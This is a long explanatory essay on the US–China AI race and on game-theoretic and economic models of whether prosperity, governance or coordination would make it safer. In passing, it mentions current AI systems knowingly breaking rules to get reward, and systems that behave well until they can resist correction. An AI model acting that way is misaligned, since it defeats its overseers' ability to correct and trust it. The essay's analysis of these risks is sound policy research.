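# The AI race between great powers: is prosperity, good governance or international coordination the best way to reduce the risk?

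## What is the AI race between great powers, and what could make it safer?

The AI race is a competition between states, above all the United States and China, in which each side speeds up its development of artificial intelligence because it fears that the other will gain a decisive advantage first. If two countries invest heavily in AI for their own reasons, and neither would slow down if the other stopped, they are not racing. Scholars disagree about whether the United States and China are racing in this sense today.

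The race matters for safety because officials and companies often cite their rivals as their reason for not slowing down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already make this argument. Broadly, there are three ways to make such a competition safer: people and countries could become richer, each state could govern itself better, or the rivals could make binding agreements with one another.

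### Who competes, and for what

Companies build most of the AI in question, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These firms want income, and they compete with domestic rivals as much as with foreign ones. Governments shape what the firms do through export licences, regulation and money, and their armed forces want AI for cyberattack, defence and faster decisions in battle.

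China and the United States can both earn income from AI, but military advantage is relative, so one side has it only to the extent that the other lacks it. The largest prize, if it exists, is being first to reach superintelligence, which Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, define as an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. It would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall and colleagues consider superintelligence still theoretical, though they note that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived.

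Being first could matter because AI systems can help with AI research. Better systems would then produce better systems, faster each time, and a lead of a few months might grow into one that nobody could close. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for this to give a state a decisive military advantage. The jump in capability has to be too quick for rivals to match or interrupt, and the new system has to defeat existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation. Both are open to doubt. The political scientist James Fearon, whose view Rendall and colleagues report, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. But a race needs only the belief in a decisive prize, and some powerful people hold it. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the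 atomic bomb, to reach AGI first. President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On the Chinese side the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

American companies have the best models, but how far ahead they are depends on how the gap is measured. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical survey quoted in Business Today (2026), describes the gap as having "effectively closed", with the top American model leading by 2.7% in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper China Daily, gave a similar figure in October. Epoch AI measures the gap in time. On its index, every model at the frontier (the most capable systems in existence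 at a given moment) since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. The two findings are partly compatible, because a few percentage points on a test can take half a year to make up. But they conflict over who has led, since the AI Index also shows the two countries trading the lead several times since early 2025.

AI model rankings change quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, after a run of American releases.

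The gap in computing power is much wider. Computing power is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Stanford HAI (2026), which compiles the AI Index, puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses newer ownership data and measures by electrical power, puts China's share at around 11%.

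Much of the Chinese share depends on American chips that were smuggled into China or rented abroad. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary in favour of tighter controls, cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total near two million, or 12% of the world's capacity, which fits the ownership figure. The commentary also cites research by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which found that a quarter of China's computing power comes from machines rented abroad. Since December 2025 the US government has also licensed some sales of advanced chips to China, approving nearly 900,000 chips.

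A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts Chinese developers' access to large chip clusters in other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tightened their defences against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai may have to delay its next flagship model from November into 2027, and that researchers at DeepSeek think their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they can no longer use distillation at all. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent also expects delays. These developments are only weeks old, but the gap between US and Chinese models now looks more likely to widen than to narrow.

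The United States also leads in AI investment. Caixin Global (2026), summarising the AI Index, reports $285.9 billion in American private investment in AI and counts 50 American models to China's 30, while China leads in research publications and robots. Private investment figures leave out state funds, so they probably overstate the American lead. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by the middle of 2026.

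### Three dangers

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, so they know little about why a system behaves as it does or what it will do in new circumstances. Rendall and colleagues point out that some current systems knowingly break rules to get reward. Roussel and colleagues cite answers from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe on the largest scale. A race could raise that chance by drawing time and money away from safety work. Formal race models describe this mechanism precisely.

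War could come before anyone has built a superintelligence. A state that expects a rival's project to make its own nuclear deterrent useless has a motive to destroy the project first, by cyberattack or by bombing data centres. Katzke and Futerman argue that the leader can avoid this only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, do not know how far it has got, or think they can still win. In the last case, the race is close and leaves no time to spare for safety. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. They find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, although they note that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan adds to the risk of war because a single company there, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

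Even if the race ended peacefully and the technology stayed under control, a few people could end up with too much power. Whoever controls a system that can overwhelm foreign armies can also use it to overwhelm opponents at home. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that an American victory would preserve liberal democracy, even though people urge the United States to race in order to protect it.

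What follows is mainly about loss of control, because that would harm the winner, the loser and every bystander. It also covers war and concentrated power where they change the answer, which they can do sharply. For example, a long lead may give the front-runner time to be careful, but it also gives the rival a reason to attack and leaves nobody to check the winner.

### Two ways to describe the trap

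Whether fear locks both sides into racing depends on what each would gain by racing alone. Two games from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, show why. In each cell below, the first number is the United States' payoff and the second is China's, and higher numbers are better.

In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced:

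| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| US races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by also holding back and 12 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same reasoning applies to China. Both end up racing and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding back. Promises to hold back do not help, because each side gains by breaking its own.

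Now cut the payoff for racing alone from 12 to 2 and leave the rest as it was. The result is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, with the numbers that Katzke and Futerman use:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China races, the United States still does better by racing. But if China holds back, the United States now gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

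If the payoff for racing alone exceeds 10, the value of mutual restraint, a country does better by racing even when its rival holds back. Below 10, restraint requires more trust as the payoff rises. With a payoff of 2, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too. With a payoff of 9, it would need better than even odds.

So people who disagree about which game the powers are playing mostly disagree about what winning would be worth. Katzke and Futerman give winning a low value because they think a lone racer would face war, loss of control and upheaval at home. Someone who expects a controllable system and lasting dominance would set the value above 10, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues find a similar threshold in a fuller model, where the game changes from a forced race to a problem of trust if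 losing control would do enough damage.

A state can race even when it sees the danger clearly. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it had put the chance of China building one at 5%, it would have held back.

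### Three routes to a safer race

Each of the three routes would change a different part of that calculation.

Prosperity, meaning that people and countries become richer, is expected to reduce the risk by making people willing to pay more for safety. As incomes rise, an extra dollar adds less to a person's life, while staying alive becomes more valuable. A richer public should then accept slower progress in return for a smaller chance of catastrophe, and its government should see less to gain from racing alone. Economists measure this willingness to pay with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. For someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, that value is $10 million. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that growth might also ease the tensions between states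 that feed a race. This approach needs no treaty, and nobody has to pursue it for the sake of AI safety.

Governance quality is how well a state makes, applies and corrects its rules, including its competence, honesty, accountability and respect for the rule of law. A capable regulator can examine a company's system before release and understand what it finds, and leaders who answer to the public have more reason to consider harms to the public. In the American example, better rules would lower the 10% risk of losing control, even if the country built at the same speed. Each state can improve its own governance without the other's consent, although the danger from a badly governed rival remains.

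Coordination means that states bind one another. They might adopt a common rule, which is a limit on development that applies to every competitor, and back it with verification, which gives each party ways to check that the others are complying. The limit could be a ban, or it could be pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety research and institutions can keep up. Such an agreement is meant to lower the 20%, the fear that the other side will go ahead anyway. Good evidence that the rival is holding back is enough in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement also needs a penalty large enough to bring the 12 below 10. Past agreements between rivals, and the US–Chinese summits of 2026, give some idea of how hard that is.

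The routes can support one another, since a treaty on AI does little if the governments that sign it cannot enforce it at home. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should instead stay well ahead, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" and the leader could use part of that lead to work on safety.

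## Why would competition make AI developers less careful?

Testing an AI system and learning how to control it take staff, computing power and time that a developer could otherwise spend on making the system more capable. A developer without rivals can accept the delay, but one with rivals might lose the race while it is still testing. A catastrophe would hurt the winner too, so each developer has to weigh a better chance of winning against a higher chance of disaster. In most formal models of that choice, competition pushes developers towards speed. The models differ on how strong this effect is, and on whether extra rivals or better information make the problem worse.

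### Two teams and one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the simplest model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

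Winning with an AI that works is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. Both choose the same safety level, s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning goes up by about 0.01. A win is worth s, the probability that the AI works, and a loss is worth nothing, so the team gains 0.01 × s. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.01 × ½. The team therefore gains overall from cutting safety as long as s is above ½.

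Starting from perfect safety, the two teams would undercut each other until both reached a safety level of ½, where the chance of disaster is 50% and each team can expect a payoff of ¼. Much as in the prisoner's dilemma, both would have done better if they had kept to perfect safety, because each would have won just as often and could have expected ½.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive also give the chance of disaster in other cases:

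| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

With five teams, each wins only one time in five, so cutting its own safety seldom harms it. Lower enmity helps because losing to a successful rival is less bad. A higher µ helps because it makes ability matter more than corner-cutting, so teams gain little by skimping on safety.

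Knowledge of teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak may cut corners on safety because that is its best hope of winning. When all capabilities are public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, so a narrow lead leaves room for almost none. If µ is 4, two teams are more likely to have similar capabilities than to both be weak, so the race is most dangerous when all capabilities are public. With less enmity between teams, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

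The model is useful for showing whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but these percentages aren't forecasts. It assumes that each unit of safety reduces performance by exactly one unit, and it allows a team to choose so little safety that disaster is certain.

### What rivals know about each other

In that model, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck and has two states compete instead of teams. Its "decisiveness" parameter sets how much the outcome depends on performance rather than luck. When decisiveness is 1, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time. When it is 10, a state with the same lead wins 73% of the time, and the leader's chance of winning approaches 100% as decisiveness rises further.

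More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know how close they are. Two states that learn they are far apart feel less pressure to cut corners, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up, but if they learn they are close, both cut corners. In the numerical example that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, public knowledge is safer until decisiveness reaches about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and secrecy is safer above that level.

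Public tests put American and Chinese AI systems only months apart. If a lead of that size would not decide who dominates, open information about capabilities should make the race less intense. If it would, the two countries are in the situation where this model predicts the most corner-cutting.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with weapons programmes. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American officials could not check this and believed they were far behind, so they built missiles quickly. By 1961 they had learned that the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The example fits the model only loosely, because it is about building too many missiles rather than unsafe ones.

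The atomic bomb is a closer match. Around 1940 nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their findings. By 1942 American officials could predict how long the work would take. Spending on the bomb then rose to 0.4% of national income. The first test went ahead even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was improbable, but they stayed uneasy until the test was over.

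Two extensions of the model make the outlook worse. If the loser also runs dangerous tests during the race, both sides invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. If one state minds a disaster less than its rival does, the more careful state reduces its own safety efforts in response.

People in a laboratory seem to react to rivals in a similar way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game with at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Every unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

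Fernández Domingos and Han expected players facing a 90% risk of a setback to be more careful than those facing 60%, but found no difference. A player's general taste for risk did not predict unsafe choices either. However, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original hypotheses had failed. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

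### Are more companies worse than two?

A company gains by getting ahead of a rival's AI project, but not by having one of its own projects overtake another. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study the effect of this rivalry by splitting a fixed pool of resources among more and more companies. The companies then put more of the pool into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

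Once the number of companies passes a certain threshold, they race to build AGI even though each expects it to do the company more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in an account by Dziuda's school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a company that drops out would suffer any catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Extra resources always bring AGI forward, but when the number of companies is below the same threshold, giving each one more computing power can lower the risk, because some of it goes to safety. In that case, limits on chips would slow the race without necessarily making it safer.

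Polborn (2025) reached a different result in an earlier model, in which the danger appears as soon as there is a second competitor and further competitors make everyone less reckless. Armstrong and colleagues also found cases in which extra teams reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and the best of many teams is seldom weak. So the models give different answers on whether adding a fifth company to four increases the risk. Their results are much more consistent in showing that two competitors are more dangerous than one, which is the comparison that matters most for the United States and China.

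### How much slower would a common rule be?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much time is lost when companies race. Gan models three identical companies during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between research that makes AI more capable, safety research, and services for customers. At full speed, it uses 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers. Its computing power doubles every six months, regardless of how the company uses it.

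The danger at any moment is the hazard, meaning the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to a chance of about 11% over a year. Part of the danger is state risk, which continues for as long as AI of a given power exists. The other part is transition risk, which companies incur once, in moving to a more powerful system. Safety knowledge reduces both:

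hazard = (state risk + transition risk × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64%. Companies that slow down therefore know more about safety when they reach each dangerous stage, but they also spend longer there. If research had no effect on later hazards, delay would only add months of exposure, so racing companies would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require it. The case for slowing down depends more on the assumption that safety research reduces later hazards than on any other.

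Companies also have to slow down a great deal to make much difference. Halving the share for capability research only delays the end of the takeoff period from 18 months to 22, because computing power keeps growing.

A company will wait another month if the delay removes enough hazard. How much is enough depends on the company's impatience, the hazard externality (the part of the added danger that falls on others) and the contest for the prize. Gan assumes that money is worth 0.25% less for each month a company has to wait for it, so a company that owned the whole industry would wait whenever a month's delay removed at least 0.25% of hazard. (Gan adds up the monthly hazards over the whole period, so a cut of 1% means 0.01 off a total that starts at 1.39.) With three companies, a catastrophe would destroy what all three own, but each considers only its own third of the loss, so the required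 cut triples to 0.75%.

Companies also compete for commercial leadership, which is worth half of everything they stand to gain. A one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three were level. With this contest added, a company accepts a month's delay only if the delay removes at least 8.3% of the hazard.

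| | Hazard a month's delay must remove | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that sets the same research share for every company lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 5.8%. If the rule also makes every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance falls to 4.1%. Without a limit on speed, the same safety requirement leaves the chance at 54%, because companies use some of the extra safety to go faster. Agreements that audit safety but do not limit speed, such as the White House accord of September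 2026, therefore do not stop the race in this model.

Whether the contest or the externality matters more depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction achieved under the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. On average over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

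Counting only part of the harm and competing for a prize multiply each other's effects. A company that counts only a third of the harm gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Either cause alone could support only a slow race.

The split also depends on how dangerous AI is. When Gan repeats the calculation for a race with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest explains 69% of the difference if it is counted first, 20% if it is counted second, and 44% on average. So on average, the contest is the larger cause only in the more dangerous case.

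### If companies published everything

In Gan's model, if every company published its findings about AI capabilities immediately, the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to. No company could get ahead, because its rivals would have every discovery at the same moment. Each company's research would also move the whole industry forward, so a company that sped up would bring the benefits and the danger closer in the same proportion for everyone. It would therefore have no reason to choose a faster pace than the industry as a whole would want.

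This is consistent with the finding that public information can be dangerous. Telling a rival how far you have got may alarm it, but sharing the discovery itself removes your lead. In practice, though, publication falls well short of this ideal. A company that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and companies can keep their best work private. Foreign rivals can also read the findings, which Gan's model leaves out. If American companies published and Chinese ones did not, the contest between the countries would remain.

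### How far to trust the numbers, and whether they apply to states

Gan takes three of the model's central assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These are the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies. He also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore cannot show that a race would take 18 months, but it does calculate the 69 months from its assumptions.

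If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality alone would push companies beyond the race that Gan assumes, so no contest of any strength could reproduce it. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates between 5% and 10%. Those estimates are not specifically about a fast takeoff, which should be more dangerous than average, but they are low enough to make the contest's role uncertain. Gan also assumes that each company chooses one research share and keeps it, so no company can reward a rival for slowing down.

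The results would apply to the United States and China only if each government had enough control over its companies to set their overall speed. A catastrophe would also have to hurt both countries wherever it began, and both governments would have to believe this. Finally, a lead of a few months would have to bring a lasting advantage, as it does in the competition for customers.

Even then, the sizes would differ for states and companies. A government should count the lives of its own citizens, which Gan's companies do not, so it ought to be more patient than a company, though it would still ignore deaths abroad. But winning could matter more to a state, because a state that loses might fear for its independence, while a company that loses keeps its business. The two countries also have very unequal shares of the world's computing power, whereas Gan's companies are identical.

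Models built for states suggest that hostility matters a great deal. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states tend to choose less safety as enmity grows, and a highly decisive race can become as dangerous as possible while enmity is still low. The American research organisation RAND has modelled a race between states to reach AGI, and suggests that their incentives will continue to favour acceleration. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can watch each other and slow down out of self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might apply to the United States and China.

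My reading of these models would be too generous if it ignored a more basic objection, which is that competition often makes products safer.

### When competition rewards safety

A carmaker with a bad safety record loses customers. In most industries, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), buyers pay more for products they believe to be safe, courts make companies pay for the harm they do, and regulators punish carelessness. Companies that expect to be in business for a long time therefore have good reason to be careful. Being first may not be worth much either, since a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

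*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how competition can strengthen the incentive to invest in safety. Suppose several travel agencies use the same chatbot, which sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Every mistake loses the agency money or damages its reputation. An agency that pays for extra safety training has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. In Tsoy's model, competing firms generally invest more in safety than would be best for their joint profits. The travel agencies can take business from their rivals by being safer, whereas Gan's companies have to do it by being faster.

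The company that supplies the chatbot may still invest too little, because the agencies' fees do not fully reward it for the benefit. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks.

Competition can even slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a company may delay releasing a new system to learn from a rival's experience with it. Companies become more likely to rush and release too early as their technologies become more alike.

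Evidence from other products is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) reviews research on product accidents and finds no general reason to expect competition to make companies careless about them. But it reports that competition sometimes makes products less safe, and that making companies more liable sometimes has little effect. Companies have less incentive to be careful when the harm falls on outsiders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites social media, where competition has not stopped the spread of addictive content.

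The danger of losing control of AI has most of the features that weaken these incentives. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex AI system is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace. It also notes that a company that postpones a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. No company or insurer could pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe.

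Some safety work pays for itself. An AI agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and customers will complain until the company fixes it. But if a system behaves well in ordinary use and becomes dangerous only once it is powerful enough to resist correction, its maker loses no sales before that point. A regulator or insurer could make the company pay for the risk only if it could detect the problem first. Making states pay is harder still, because no court or insurer can charge a government for the danger it creates abroad.

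## When would rivals slow down out of self-interest?

A government that loses control of an AI system would suffer along with everyone else. If it expects enough harm to itself, it may slow down without a treaty or regulator. In several recent models, fear of a shared disaster can hold rivals back. In another, it has no effect, however large the disaster. The results differ mainly because of different assumptions about what the winner gets and how the rival would respond.

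### A race without a finishing line

Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge improves at a constant speed, g, which is below full speed, and sets a steadily rising safety threshold. There is no danger while the more advanced of the two companies' systems is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a risk of disaster, which can grow with the distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

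A company's profits grow at a rate α when it advances at full speed and shrink at a rate β when its rival does. Because α is larger than β, both companies get richer if they advance together, though neither can ever win outright.

Suppose the two are level with each other and with the threshold. If they pace, both advance at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. If they race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they also face the hazard, λ. To keep the algebra simple, let λ be the same at any distance above the threshold. A hazard of 5% a year lowers the expected value of future profits by as much as five percentage points of lost growth would, so the companies can weigh one directly against the other. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth. Pacing together therefore pays at least as well as racing together when

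λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

For example, let full-speed progress add 20% a year to a company's own profits and take 10% a year off its rival's, and let safety knowledge advance at half of full speed. (These are the proportions in one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, scaled down to yearly rates.) Profits then grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both pace, so pacing is better for both if the hazard of racing is above 5% a year. With a discount rate of 30%, the companies' prospects are worth these multiples of their current annual profit:

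| Hazard while racing | Both pace | Both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 4.0 | 4.5 | Only racing |
| 8% a year | 4.0 | 3.6 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% a year | 4.0 | 3.1 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 8% a year, both companies would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone. If one is slightly ahead and slows down while its rival keeps racing, it is safer only until the rival catches up, and it gives up (1 − g)α of growth, which is 10 percentage points here. So slowing down against a rival that never slows is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 10% a year. Between 5% and 10%, the companies are in a trust dilemma. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples in this range, a leader that slows down alone ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced.

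Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If safety knowledge advanced at a tenth of full speed, the two limits would rise from 5% and 10% to 9% and 18%.

The pacing strategy is also hard on the leader, which has to wait while the other company catches up. For the United States, that would mean letting China close the gap. If AI has already gone far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader will not wait at all, because it would give up growth during the pause and still face years of danger.

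In this model, greater hostility can give rivals more reason to slow down. If a rival's progress took 19% a year off a company's profits instead of 10%, racing together would bring almost no growth, and pacing together would be better at any hazard above 0.5% a year. Each company holds back because it expects the other to resume racing if it races. That threat works only while the other company can still respond, so a decisive victory would change the result.

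### What secrecy does to restraint

A company may also use a new system internally for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh add such a delay between development and release. A company can then race in secret, build a lead, and keep it after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

The more the companies gain from pacing, the more delay they can tolerate. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the companies in the example above can tolerate a delay of up to about three and a half years if the hazard is 8% a year. That falls to about ten months at 6% and about five months at 5.5%. Above 10%, they can tolerate any delay. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work.

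*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, looks at companies that can stop but not start again. When the danger is high relative to profits, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they cannot observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will give up first.

### A race that somebody wins

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each country decides once whether to race or pause, and the race ends when one country builds superintelligence. A country that pauses can still build it first, but it works more slowly and with complete safety. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate for human extinction in these surveys is often about 5%, but the researchers consider other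 catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control, more likely.

The outcome depends on four variables. The capability gap is how far ahead one country is. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. Technological uncertainty determines how reliably the more capable country wins. The last variable is the harm from losing control, measured on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

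These variables produce four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, they will either both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The formulas that Roussel and colleagues give in their appendix show how bad a loss of control has to be for each world. The figures below are for a race in which the winner takes everything and capability counts for a lot:

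| | Two level rivals | One side has an 88% chance of winning an even race |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Cost below 1.6 | Cost below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A cost of 1.6 means that a catastrophe is worse than a safe defeat by 1.6 times the difference between a safe victory and a safe defeat. People have disagreed greatly about such comparisons. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the first atomic test destroying the atmosphere. That implies an enormous cost, whereas the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies one below zero.

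For evenly matched rivals, cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8, so mutual restraint becomes possible even if a catastrophe is less bad than victory is good. If the risk from racing is assumed to be 5% instead of 15%, the threshold rises to 2.9.

A clear lead makes the leader more careful, but the laggard then needs a stronger reason to hold back, because a risky sprint is its best chance of winning. If only the laggard races, the risk is still lower than if both do. In the example with a clear leader, the chance of catastrophe is about 6% instead of 15%.

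Two of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Anyone can check the model's formulas, which predict a race for some values, so this affiliation matters more for the paper's other claim, that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people think. That claim depends on which evidence of changing opinion the authors chose. The model also leaves out what happens after the first country succeeds. A losing country could still cause a catastrophe by building its own unsafe system.

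### When the prize and the danger grow together

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the case for racing is also a case against it. People who want the United States to race say that superintelligence would defeat any army in the world, but such a system could also defeat the army of the country that built it if that country lost control. A decisive lead also requires a sudden jump in capability, which is when methods of control are least likely to keep up. In the terms used by Roussel and colleagues, a large winner's advantage comes with a large cost of losing control.

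Espionage creates a similar problem. An American project gives the United States little advantage if China can steal the results, but China has more reason to attack if it cannot steal them.

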